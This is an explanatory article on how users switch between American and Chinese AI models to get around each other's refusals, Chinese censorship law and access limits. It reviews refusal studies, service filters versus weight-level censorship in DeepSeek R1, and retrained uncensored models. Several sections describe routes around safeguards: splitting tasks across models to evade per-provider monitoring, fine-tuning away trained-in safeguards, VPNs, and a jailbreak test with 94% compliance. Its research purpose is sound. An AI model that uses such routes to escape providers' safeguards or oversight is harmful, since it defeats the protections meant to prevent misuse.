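# Using rival countries' AI models to get around each other's restrictions

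## What it means to use several models to get around restrictions

Companies in the United States and China make most of the leading large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and the two countries' models refuse different requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that in October 2025 ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and that the campaign apparently went ahead without ChatGPT's help. In July 2026 the safety filters of American models blocked the security team of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from analysing the logs of an attack on the company, and the team completed the analysis with the Chinese model GLM-5.2, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and Fortune (2026).

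Switching means taking a request, or part of a task, to a second model because the first restricts it. The Hugging Face team clearly did this. The influence operator may have too, since the operator's status reports mention locally run Chinese models, though a smear campaign doesn't require a model. Switching differs from jailbreaking, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as submitting prompts designed to bypass a system's safeguards. Someone who switches leaves the first model's safeguards intact and needs no special skill.

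### Three kinds of restriction

China's rules on generative AI require providers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the state sets that boundary and leaves companies to turn it into working rules for their models. A company that risks punishment for allowing too much, but little for blocking too much, has reason to refuse more than the law requires. Political content rules like these target particular subjects. Liu and colleagues found Chinese models more likely to refuse a request about political activity in Beijing than the same request about Washington or an invented town. Their experiment does not establish that the law causes this difference, which could also come from the models' training text. But American companies have no duty to enforce Beijing's political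 rules, so an American model is an obvious alternative for a user who runs into one.

Safety rules, such as those against helping with weapons or hacking, come mainly from the companies themselves, and they differ enormously between companies. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 protein-design prompts, running each prompt five times. The prompts came in sets of three that posed the same kind of task with a different target: a harmless human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, or a toxin or tightly controlled agent. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B refused 0.1% of the time, while Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused 94.6% of the time. The company that made a model predicted refusal, with Anthropic's models refusing far more often than the other models as a group. The company's country did not predict refusal, although the study included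 only six Asian models and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The same researchers tried 15 more prompts with openly harmful aims, which any careful model should refuse. Seven American models and one Chinese model refused at least 95% of the time. One American, one French and one Chinese model each refused once in 75 tries. A user whose request is refused on safety grounds may therefore find another model from the same country that will answer it.

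Access limits restrict who can use a model. OpenAI, for example, does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China. In one case of misuse that OpenAI judged likely to be Chinese in origin, the users had reached the service through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. Users shut out by such a limit cannot submit a request for the model to refuse. Their nearest substitute is a model from their own country or one that anybody can download.

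### How a model comes to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection, which its maker chooses and can filter to remove dangerous material. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review of technical safeguards, found signs that filtering works better against complex harms, such as help with building weapons, than against simple ones like offensive text. Makers can't be sure they have removed everything, though. Training text can also introduce political bias. Research that Liu and colleagues cite found state-controlled media in training collections, and found that this material makes a model's answers more favourable to the leaders and institutions those media promote.

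Next, in post-training, people rate the model's answers, and the maker adjusts the model to produce more of what they rated highly, including refusals of requests the maker does not want it to fulfill. Makers also attack their own models with trick prompts and train them to resist such prompts. Everything the model has learned by then is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine what it writes.

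The provider can place service filters around the finished model. These are separate programs that check a request before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user. Users and researchers often cannot tell whether a filter or the model itself refused a request. Liu and colleagues counted blocks by the inspection system on Alibaba's Qwen service as refusals. When Weidener and colleagues tested Anthropic's models on the 15 openly harmful prompts, every refusal came back as a filter notice. Because their test could not separate the model from its filters, they read their Anthropic figures as a measure of the company's whole service.

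Account rules are the outermost layer of restrictions. A hosted model is one that users can reach only through a company's app or programming interface, so the company can log requests, ban accounts or refuse customers from a whole country.

### What changes when the weights are public

An open-weight model is one whose files are public, so anyone with the hardware can run and modify it. Self-hosting a model means running it on one's own or rented machines, without using the maker's servers.

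| Layer | Where it sits | On a self-hosted copy |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | In the weights | Remains, and is hard to reverse |
| Post-training | In the weights | Remains until someone retrains the model |
| Service filters | On the provider's servers | Absent |
| Account rules | On the provider's servers | Absent |

As Liu and colleagues point out, every copy of a model includes the political restrictions in its weights, so these can affect users in countries where the rules behind them don't apply. Restrictions that exist only in a provider's filter are not copied with the model.

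Further training can also remove safeguards that the maker trained in. Bengio and colleagues report that training on fewer than 100 examples can undo attempts to make a model unlearn dangerous knowledge, while filtering the original training text seems to hold up better. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn that retraining on ordinary, well-meant data can weaken safeguards by accident. The framework, which Z.AI, the maker of GLM-5.2, wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, acknowledges that once the weights are released, the developer can no longer see how people use the model or trace misuse to a source, and can fix a flaw only for those who choose to install the fix.

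The developer of a closed model can update, restrict or withdraw it, as the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point notes, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the misuse of open-weight models as a matter of shared international interest.

Some people can't run the largest open-weight models themselves because doing so takes expensive hardware and expertise. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of these models to concentrate among well-resourced actors. Others can rent access from a hosting company, which may add its own filters.

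### Four patterns of use

The simplest pattern is to ask a second model after the first refuses. The user copies the request into another app or changes one setting in a routing service, which offers many companies' models through a single account.

A user can also give different parts of a task to different models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), the summary that accompanied its threat report, notes that hostile actors may use different models at different points in their work. Each provider then sees only a fragment, which may look harmless. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) showed that testing each model alone does not detect misuse made possible by combining models.

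A reader can also put the same question to an American and a Chinese model and compare their answers, even when neither refuses. The answers may differ for reasons other than censorship. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) tested whether models assume the institutions of their maker's country when the answer depends on the country. When the researchers told the models to give one direct answer, fewer than 1% of replies covered more than one country's framework, so someone who wants a quick answer from a single model will usually get one country's version.

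Finally, a user can pick an open-weight model already modified to refuse less. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models of this kind on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. Including copies and variants, 38% of the repositories derived from Chinese base models and 57% from Western ones. The Chinese share of new repositories rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025 and has since stayed near half. 10a Labs attributes this to the wide availability of Alibaba's Qwen models, and found no sign of a deliberate move towards Chinese models. The country of origin of a modified model therefore matters less than whether its weights are public.

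None of these patterns shows the user's intent. A reader in China who asks an American model about a forbidden subject is evading censorship. Hugging Face's defenders had to submit real attack commands to have them explained, and an attacker would submit much the same material. The company complained that the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Even the use of a modified model doesn't establish intent. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that were built on modified models or recommended them. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, meaning that they could serve legitimate or harmful ends.

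### How much stays blocked

If someone can use several models, only the requests that all of them block stay blocked. Suppose that, out of 1,000 requests, model A blocks 300 and model B blocks 50. If A blocks everything that B blocks, 50 requests stay blocked. If they have no blocked requests in common, none stay blocked. If the two are independent, so that knowing A's response to a request doesn't help predict B's, then B blocks 5% of the 300 that A blocks, and 15 stay blocked.

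More generally, if two models block shares *a* and *b* of all requests, the share that both block is at most the smaller of *a* and *b*. It is at least *a* + *b* − 1, or zero if that is negative, and it equals *a* × *b* if they block requests independently. Adding another model can lower the share that every model blocks but can't raise it, so that share never exceeds what the most permissive available model blocks.

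Real refusals are not independent, although assuming that they are simplifies the arithmetic. In RefusalBench, the refusals of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 correlated negatively with those of all four Anthropic models. Anthropic's models refused design tasks most, while R1's few refusals were almost entirely of requests to write analysis scripts. R1 refused just 0.3% of requests, so pairing it with Claude Opus 4.7, which refused 90.9%, leaves at most 0.3% blocked by both. Pairing Opus 4.7 with Kimi K2.6, also a Chinese model, leaves at least 85.5% blocked.

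This calculation counts every answer as a success, but the model willing to answer may be less capable. In late 2025, Bengio and colleagues estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones and that the gap was shrinking. The open-weight model was good enough for Hugging Face's logs, where the team used it to work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. Other tasks need a more capable model. In the invented example with A and B independent, if B does well on only two thirds of the 285 requests it takes over from A, switching recovers 190 requests and leaves 110 of A's original 300 unmet. Some answers are also incomplete by design. In RefusalBench, 15.8% of all responses attempted the task but left out substantial parts of it.

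The count also leaves out slanted answers, which follow an official line or omit what contradicts it. Because a slanted answer looks like any other, it gives the user no sign that they should try another model, whereas a refusal does. Deflection is also harder to spot than an open refusal, and Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models deflected more and refused outright less when the requests were in Chinese. Comparing answers can reveal slant, but only if the user already doubts the first answer or routinely compares answers.

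## 2023 and 2024: Chinese law and American company policy produce different refusals

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 but never launched it in China, citing conditions that made it "difficult or impossible" to operate there in line with its mission, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Why are Chinese tech giants silencing ChatGPT?*. Time reported that people in China used it anyway by registering with an overseas friend's phone number, buying logins on the online marketplace Taobao, or using bots on the messaging app WeChat that relayed questions to ChatGPT.

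In February 2023 Chinese regulators told Tencent, which owns WeChat, and the payments company Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms, either directly or through third parties, according to Tech Wire Asia's *China denies local tech giants the right to offer ChatGPT-like services* (2023). Companies planning a similar chatbot had to report to regulators first. State media called ChatGPT a tool the US government used to spread misinformation. Both OpenAI and the Chinese government had blocked ChatGPT in China before the country adopted its rules on generative AI.

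### The Interim Measures

In April 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published draft rules requiring "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and outputs. Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls this standard effectively impossible to meet. Chinese scholars proposed softer wording, and technology companies, particularly Baidu, lobbied for it. The final text requires companies only to take effective measures to improve those qualities in their training data.

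Seven government bodies, led by the CAC, issued the final version, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in July 2023, and it took effect on 15 August. The policy archive AGORA holds an unofficial English translation (2023). Article 2 limits the rules to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't apply to a company or university that develops a model without offering it to that public.

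Article 4 requires services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of national and civic virtues. They must not produce content that incites people to subvert the state or overturn the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. The article also bans material that most countries restrict to some degree, such as the promotion of terrorism, ethnic hatred and obscenity, and it covers discrimination, privacy and intellectual property. It names no forbidden events or people, so a company must judge for itself whether a factual account of a protest harms the nation's image, and it bears the risk of judging wrongly.

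Article 17 requires services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities before launch. This was another concession, since the April draft would have required an assessment of every service offered to the public (Library of Congress, 2023). The narrower rule probably exempts few general-purpose chatbots, because a system that discusses news and politics with millions of people can plausibly influence public opinion.

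Article 9 holds the company responsible, as the producer, for what its model writes. Under Article 14, a company that finds illegal output must stop it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. It must also limit or suspend service to users who break the law, and keep records. Article 19 requires it to explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors. Penalties come mostly from existing laws on cybersecurity and data. Where those laws set no penalty, Article 21 allows the authorities to issue warnings and correction orders and, in serious cases, to order the company to suspend the service.

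Article 20 treats foreign services separately. If one breaks the rules, the CAC tells other agencies to take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking it. Blocking gives China a way to act against OpenAI, which it can't fine for an answer about Tiananmen Square as easily as it can fine Baidu.

### How the rules reach a model

The Measures do not specify how a company should test a chatbot. A standards committee linked to the CAC filled this gap in February 2024 with a technical document that became the basis for a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, which took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks, and the first group repeats Article 4's list of banned content almost word for word.

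The standard covers each stage of a model's production. If more than 5% of the material sampled from a source is illegal or "unhealthy", the company must not train on that source. The standard recommends testing with a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and a bank of at least 2,000 questions, updated monthly. At least 90% of the sampled answers must contain none of the 31 risks.

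A refusal contains none of those risks either, so a model could pass that test by refusing everything. The standard therefore calls for two more banks of at least 500 questions each, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. The second bank includes questions about China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs. The model has to answer these without breaking any content rule, so a company can't pass this part by training it to decline all talk of Chinese politics. The safest answer to a question about the political system is the official account, which gives companies a reason to train their models to give slanted answers as well as refusals.

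Political topics were central to testing before the standard existed. The Diplomat (2025) describes a safety assessment that sorted political questions into five categories: the country's political direction, core values, territorial sovereignty, important historical issues and religion. CAC teams also ran their own compliance audits, which the Carnegie Endowment says focused on whether models gave "appropriate" answers to politically sensitive questions.

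In *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* (early 2024), Yu explained that companies meet these demands in two ways. They post-train the model to align its answers with official values, and they add a keyword filter that makes the user restart the conversation when a sensitive term appears. Yu put the same political statements to versions of Chinese models on Hugging Face and on Chinese platforms. On Hugging Face, Alibaba's Qwen called the freedom to mock national leaders a fundamental right. On Alibaba's own platform, it replied that the answer depended on the type of regime. The test was small, and Qwen and Baichuan sometimes gave the opposite answer when Yu repeated a question, so it gives only a rough idea of what the platforms added.

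Companies filed 64 generative AI services through this process in 2023, 238 in 2024 and 446 in 2025, for a total of 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026 the total had reached 1,245, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 apps had completed a simpler registration with local offices, which is for products that call a model already on file. An app built on an unfiled American model cannot register this way.

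The Carnegie Endowment sees the faster pace of approvals up to 2024 as a sign that Beijing had grown confident it could control models' output. The increase in approvals also reflects a boom in the number of products. Carnegie thinks Beijing is somewhat tolerant also because a chatbot answers one person at a time, so a stray answer about Taiwan threatens the party less than a post that spreads across social media.

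### The "Clear and Bright" campaign

On 30 April 2025 the CAC announced a three-month campaign against the abuse of AI, part of the long-running "Clear and Bright" series of internet clean-ups. Most of its targets had little to do with political speech. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) lists tools that undress people in photographs, the cloning of faces and voices without permission, and unregistered AI services. A translation of the CAC's notice in National Law Review (2025) also lists harm to minors and the sale of courses on illegal AI tools. In the first phase the authorities removed more than 3,500 products and 960,000 pieces of illegal content and acted against 3,700 accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Central Cyberspace Affairs Office reports first phase results* (2025).

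These totals are therefore weak evidence about political censorship. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* quotes better evidence from the CAC's account of the campaign in Beijing, in which the regulator itself links the campaign to changes in training data and filters. The model maker Baichuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and wrote strict rules for collecting text from the web. The security company 360 and a firm called DeepInsight Technology improved their systems for recognising and blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content.

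In a four-month campaign that began on 30 April 2026, China also checked whether large models were properly registered and had safety reviews in place, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration confirmed enforcement results of AI application investigation* (2026) lists Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek among the companies involved. The visible totals again mostly concerned content on platforms. Around 1 September, the OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026) counted over 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps removed or penalised.

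### American rules in the same years

In 2023 and 2024 American companies could release a chatbot without government approval, and they wrote their own usage policies. OpenAI's 2023 policies barred uses such as generating malware and developing weapons. Companies could tighten or loosen their restrictions quickly. Yu recalls that Google turned off Gemini's ability to create images of people days after launch because it had produced absurdities such as Chinese fighters in the Opium War dressed as British redcoats. Chinese companies can change their filters just as fast, but they can't drop the political rules.

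Separately from these content rules, OpenAI kept a list of countries where it supported access to its services. Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) reports that the list left out China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. For a time OpenAI enforced the list loosely. China blocked the ChatGPT app, but developers there could still build products on OpenAI's models through its programming interface, or API. Wency Chen of the South China Morning Post reported that they reached it through proxies and servers outside the country.

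In June 2024 OpenAI wrote to developers in China that it would block their traffic from 9 July, in Hong Kong as well as the mainland. A spokeswoman told Bloomberg that the company was "taking additional steps" against traffic from unsupported regions (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* notes that OpenAI gave no specific reason, although the US government was then trying hard to deny China any advantage in AI.

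OpenAI's Chinese competitors Alibaba and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) posted notices inviting the affected developers to switch to their products. Developers who switched would be using a model governed by the Interim Measures instead of one governed by OpenAI's usage policy. Those who wanted to keep using American models could still use VPNs or resellers.

### What Pan and Xu found

Jennifer Pan of Stanford and Xu Xu of Princeton made the most detailed comparison of how different the two sets of rules made the models in this period. In a study published in PNAS Nexus in February 2026, they put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. They tested seven in 2023: the Chinese models BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Ernie Bot, and the American models GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and a modified "uncensored" Llama 2. They tested the other two, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, in 2025.

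The questions came from events that China had censored on social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. Pan and Xu asked each model all 145 questions in each of 100 separate conversations, shuffling the order each time, for about 14,500 answers per model in each language. They used Chinese and English, except with Ernie Bot, which they tested only in Chinese.

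They counted an answer as a refusal if it was shorter than 100 characters and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". This method agreed with human and AI judgements more than 90% of the time. They then measured each answer's length and checked whether it was "completely inaccurate", meaning it left out the key parts of a correct answer. A correct answer about Gao Yu, for instance, had to say that she is a journalist whom the authorities arrested.

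| Model, asked in Chinese | Year tested | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60.23% | 8.32% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | about 36% | about 22% |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | 32% | between 8.32% and 22% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% | 8.32% |
| Five American models | 2023 and 2025 | 0 to 2.8% | 6 to 10% (GPT models only) |

The difference in refusals is very large. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o refused nothing, so someone who could use either of them alongside a Chinese model would have had some kind of answer to every question. In China, however, the government blocked both models and OpenAI withheld them. Among the American models, the uncensored Llama 2 had the highest refusal rate, 2.8%, which is odd for a model altered to refuse less. Some of these answers may show ignorance, because the list of phrases counted as refusals includes "I do not know".

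Chinese models also wrote shorter answers, even after the researchers set the refusals aside. BaiChuan's averaged just 172 characters.

The results for accuracy are weaker. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were completely wrong about as often as the GPT models. The automatic scoring agreed with human judges only 83% of the time, so it is too rough to distinguish an error rate of 8% from one of 6% or 10%. BaiChuan's error rate may also look low because it refused most questions and so had fewer chances to get one wrong. DeepSeek is the clear exception, with more than twice the error rate of any GPT model.

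Pan and Xu sort the completely inaccurate answers into three kinds:

- Refutation disputes the premise of the question. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as one, and added that everyone must obey the law.
- Avoidance leaves out the main point. Asked about internet censorship, a model omitted the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites, and wrote that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law".
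- Fabrication replaces the facts with invented ones. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

The first two read like the official line. The third could be censorship or an ordinary error by a model trained on little text about Liu. The researchers accept that both occur.

Restrictions also affected questions that hardly seem political. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about Mutianyu, a popular section of the Great Wall, possibly because a nearby rock inscription praises Mao Zedong.

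### Is the law the cause?

Chinese and American models differ in their training text as well as in the laws their makers live under, but there is good evidence that training text doesn't fully explain their different refusals. Decades of censorship have removed some subjects from the Chinese internet, so a model trained on it might know less about them. If this gap in knowledge were the main cause, a model should refuse far more in Chinese than in English. All the models did refuse more in Chinese, but the difference between languages within each model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The evidence would be stronger if Chinese companies did not filter their English training text, but China's current standard requires them to filter training data in every language.

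Chinese models might also refuse more because their makers serve customers with different tastes or have less money and computing power. Pan and Xu tested this with the 30 of their 145 questions that they judged least sensitive, and checked that the censored Chinese search engine Baidu returned information on each. On these questions the Chinese models refused much less and came far closer to the American ones. A general lack of skill or resources would have caused refusals here too, so the test is strong evidence against that explanation. It does less to rule out gaps in the training text. Topics that are easy to find on Baidu are also well covered in Chinese training text, so such gaps would produce the same pattern.

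The version of ChatGLM in the study came out before the Measures took effect on 15 August 2023. It refused 10% of the questions, while the Chinese models released afterwards refused at least 32%. American models' refusal rates changed little over the same period. This pattern is consistent with the law having increased refusals, but the study includes only one early Chinese model, and ChatGLM's academic origins may also explain why it refused less.

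Pan and Xu's study is observational. They compared existing models at particular moments and could not change the law for some companies while leaving it in place for others. They conclude only that regulation may be an important cause of the difference and that the other explanations cannot account for all of it. Other evidence supports this. Chinese law requires these restrictions, the regulator audits for them, and the regulator reports that companies changed their training data and filters during its 2025 campaign. It would be surprising if the law had little effect, though the study can't show how much of BaiChuan's 60% is due to it.

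The rates also depend on how the researchers asked. They used one wording per question, and calling Ai Weiwei an artist instead of a pro-democracy activist might have changed the result. They queried the models through programming interfaces, but people who use the companies' apps can face further blocks. In manual tests, Ernie Bot sometimes told the user to change the subject and then erased the conversation. The researchers also observed account-level censorship.

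Even the newest of the nine models, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, are well over a year behind the models people use in December 2026, and newer audits have tested their successors. The percentages describe the first generation of models made under the Measures and one prominent model tested in 2025, so they do not reliably predict what a current Chinese model will refuse.

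## 2025: DeepSeek R1 shows where censorship sits in a model

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out its working before answering. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) note in *R1dacted* that R1 did better than OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on several benchmarks. DeepSeek offered R1 free through an app and a website, and published its weights. By the end of the month the app had replaced ChatGPT as the most downloaded in Apple's App Store, according to Meyer (2025) in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*.

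Users around the world could now try a strong Chinese model through DeepSeek's app, which ran R1 the way the Interim Measures required in China. They could also use the public weights to run R1 themselves, or use another company's copy, without using DeepSeek's servers. Researchers could compare the two to see which restrictions came from the service and which from the model.

### One question, three kinds of answer

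When users asked the app about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, R1 began describing the 1989 massacre. The app then replaced the text with an apology that the subject was "beyond my current scope". Meyer reports the same sequence for questions about the Uyghurs, the Muslim minority whom China has suppressed in Xinjiang. A model trained never to discuss the massacre would not have started to describe it, so a filter in the service was evidently checking the answer as it appeared and deleting it partway through.

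Another company's copy of R1 runs without the filter in DeepSeek's app, so a user may get a full answer that the app would have deleted. But the copy keeps any refusals and slant from post-training, and its answers vary with the subject and the language of the question. Its output is also partly random, so the same copy can answer a question fully and refuse it an hour later.

Running R1 on your own machine does not remove all of its censorship, though many people assumed it did. TechCrunch's *No, DeepSeek isn't uncensored if you run it locally* cites a Wired investigation that found censorship in both the app and the model's training. In a copy that Wired ran locally, the model's reasoning included a reminder to "avoid mentioning" events like the Cultural Revolution and to focus on the Communist Party's "positive" aspects. The model generates this text like any other, so it isn't a leaked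 company instruction, but it does show that the slant appears even without a filter. TechCrunch also found clear censorship in a version hosted by the American company Groq.

The full R1 model is too large for a laptop, so reports about "local R1" may describe one of the small versions DeepSeek also released, which are Qwen and Llama models with some of R1's abilities added. Meyer ran one on a MacBook, and it answered questions about Tiananmen, the Uyghurs and Xi Jinping. It refused to say whether Xi had done anything bad, though it answered the same question about Donald Trump. These results come from a different model that learned from R1, so they don't establish what R1's own weights contain.

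### Censorship in the weights

About a year before R1, Yu had already found both kinds of restriction by comparing platform and Hugging Face versions. DeepSeek's model at the time gave pro-government answers in both places. Yu also asked the chatbots for a speech Trump might give about China on his first day back in office. The chatbot on DeepSeek's website refused, while the Hugging Face version wrote a conciliatory one announcing a historic agreement with Beijing.

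Baichuan's answers differed more between the two settings. Asked in Chinese whether China has the rule of law, the Hugging Face version wrote that politics can interfere with the legal system. The version on the company's website gave the official account, that courts judge independently. The model Yi, which Yu could test only on Hugging Face, showed no sign of censorship.

One result contradicted the expected pattern, as Qwen refused to write the Trump speech on Hugging Face but wrote it on Alibaba's platform. The hosted and open versions may also have differed in ways other than their filters.

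Naseh and colleagues studied what they call local censorship in R1, meaning refusals that persist when people run the model on their own machines. DeepSeek's filters can't cause these refusals, so they must come from the model's weights.

The restriction can also change how R1 reasons. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), R1 may stop reasoning step by step when a prompt mixes sensitive and ordinary items. One sensitive item can therefore worsen the answer to an otherwise harmless request.

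Censorship in Alibaba's models is similarly divided between the model and the service. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) describes a May 2025 test by SpeechMap, a public research project. SpeechMap found that the open-weight Qwen3 models censored criticism of China most thoroughly in Chinese, somewhat less in English and inconsistently in Finnish. Qwen-Max, which Alibaba offers only as a hosted model, returned an unusual number of errors, which SpeechMap interpreted as a further layer of censorship in the service.

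China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026) looked for slant in Qwen3 by getting the model to list guidelines for answering particular questions. For a question about China's international reputation for human rights, the guidelines included avoiding negative language and focusing on achievements, while those for other countries called for both positives and negatives. The researchers were still testing this method, and a model's account of its own rules may be wrong, but the difference between countries is hard to explain without some slant in the model.

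### Censorship in the service

*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, by Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, examined the filters themselves. The researchers worked with three experts on Chinese censorship to choose 80 potentially sensitive questions. They put each question to five services in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, collecting the data from 9 to 16 March 2025. They presented the study in February 2026 at NDSS, a computer security conference.

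The researchers submitted every prompt five times, for 1,200 attempts per service. A program typed each one into the website in a new chat, with web search turned on. The researchers then compared what the server sent to the browser with what the page displayed. This let them distinguish a filter's block from a refusal by the model and see at what stage the block happened.

| Service | English (of 80) | Simplified Chinese (of 80) | Traditional Chinese (of 80) | Total (of 240) |
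|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 |

The table counts questions that a service blocked at least once in five tries. All five companies operate under the same law, yet Baidu's service blocked 13 times as many questions as Doubao, which is owned by TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. The companies evidently implement the law very differently in their filters. The language of the question made much less difference.

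Every service rejected some questions before the model began to answer and deleted some answers after the model started writing them. Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi also stopped some requests after searching the web but before answering. DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao always blocked the question at the start when asked in Chinese what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. A user who asks in Chinese may therefore see no answer, while someone who asks a similar question in English may see one appear and then disappear.

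Blocks on finished or half-finished answers were far less consistent. Of 349 questions that had an answer blocked this way, only 29 had one blocked in all five tries. A filter that checks the model's text would be expected to vary like this, because the text changes between tries.

One of Qwen's answers shows that a block may have little to do with the model itself. When a user asked "Who is the leader of China?", the server sent an accurate two-sentence answer naming Xi Jinping, but the user saw only a warning about inappropriate content. The model had not refused or slanted its answer, and another host running it without the filter would have shown the full answer.

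Among questions not blocked at the start, DeepSeek's service delivered 88% of its answers when it skipped web search and 22% when it completed a search. The search results included pages from Wikipedia and the New York Times, which China blocks, so searching may have brought forbidden material into the answers. But the service automatically determined when to search, and it may have searched more often for questions that were already sensitive.

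The researchers found only 57 refusals by the models themselves in 6,000 attempts across the five services. DeepSeek's model refused 36 times, including when asked to explain the Great Leap Forward, while its filter blocked responses 230 times. The refusal counts probably understate what the models had learned to refuse, since the filters stopped many sensitive questions before the models could respond. DeepSeek's website was also running its V3 model in this test, so the count is weak evidence about R1.

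Ablove and colleagues did not count slanted answers, but they give an example. They asked Qwen five times why China had dismissed its foreign minister, Qin Gang. One answer gave the official story that it was a normal rotation of officials. The other four mentioned reports of an extramarital affair.

In February 2025 the researchers tested the services from public networks in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, and found the same consistent blocking of questions in all three places. They ran none of these tests in mainland China, where the services might block more.

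The researchers see these filters as an extension of the blocking methods that Chinese companies already used on chat apps and search engines. Gazzetta's *A Chinese AI censors by coordinates, not keywords* concludes instead that DeepSeek's censorship follows the meaning of a statement, whatever words express it. Its testers asked hundreds of questions about labour rights in traditional Chinese and again saw answers disappear mid-sentence. Both accounts could be right if DeepSeek uses a simple filter for questions and a more flexible one for answers.

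### The American government's evaluation

On 30 September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Department of Commerce, published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

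The announcement gives only this ratio, not the underlying rates, which could be 4% and 1% or 80% and 20%. CAISI was also not a neutral judge. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and the Secretary of Commerce presented the result as evidence that "American AI dominates". Still, the direction of the result is consistent with DeepSeek's poor accuracy in Pan and Xu's study.

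CAISI also tested safeguards against harmful use. When its staff used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. So a company can train a model to avoid political topics such as the Great Leap Forward and still leave its other safeguards easy to defeat.

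The 94% figure is less informative about switching than it looks, because it measures how safeguards hold up under jailbreaking, which switching does not require. R1-0528 could refuse malicious requests much more often when no jailbreak is used. The evaluation matters more for people prepared to both switch models and jailbreak them. Many copies were available to them, as downloads of DeepSeek models on sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

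### Versions retrained to answer

Public weights also let other companies change what the model had learned. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 retrained to answer political questions the original avoided. Its name refers to the year of the American Declaration of Independence. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models*, such versions of R1 refuse fewer political questions while keeping the model's reasoning ability.

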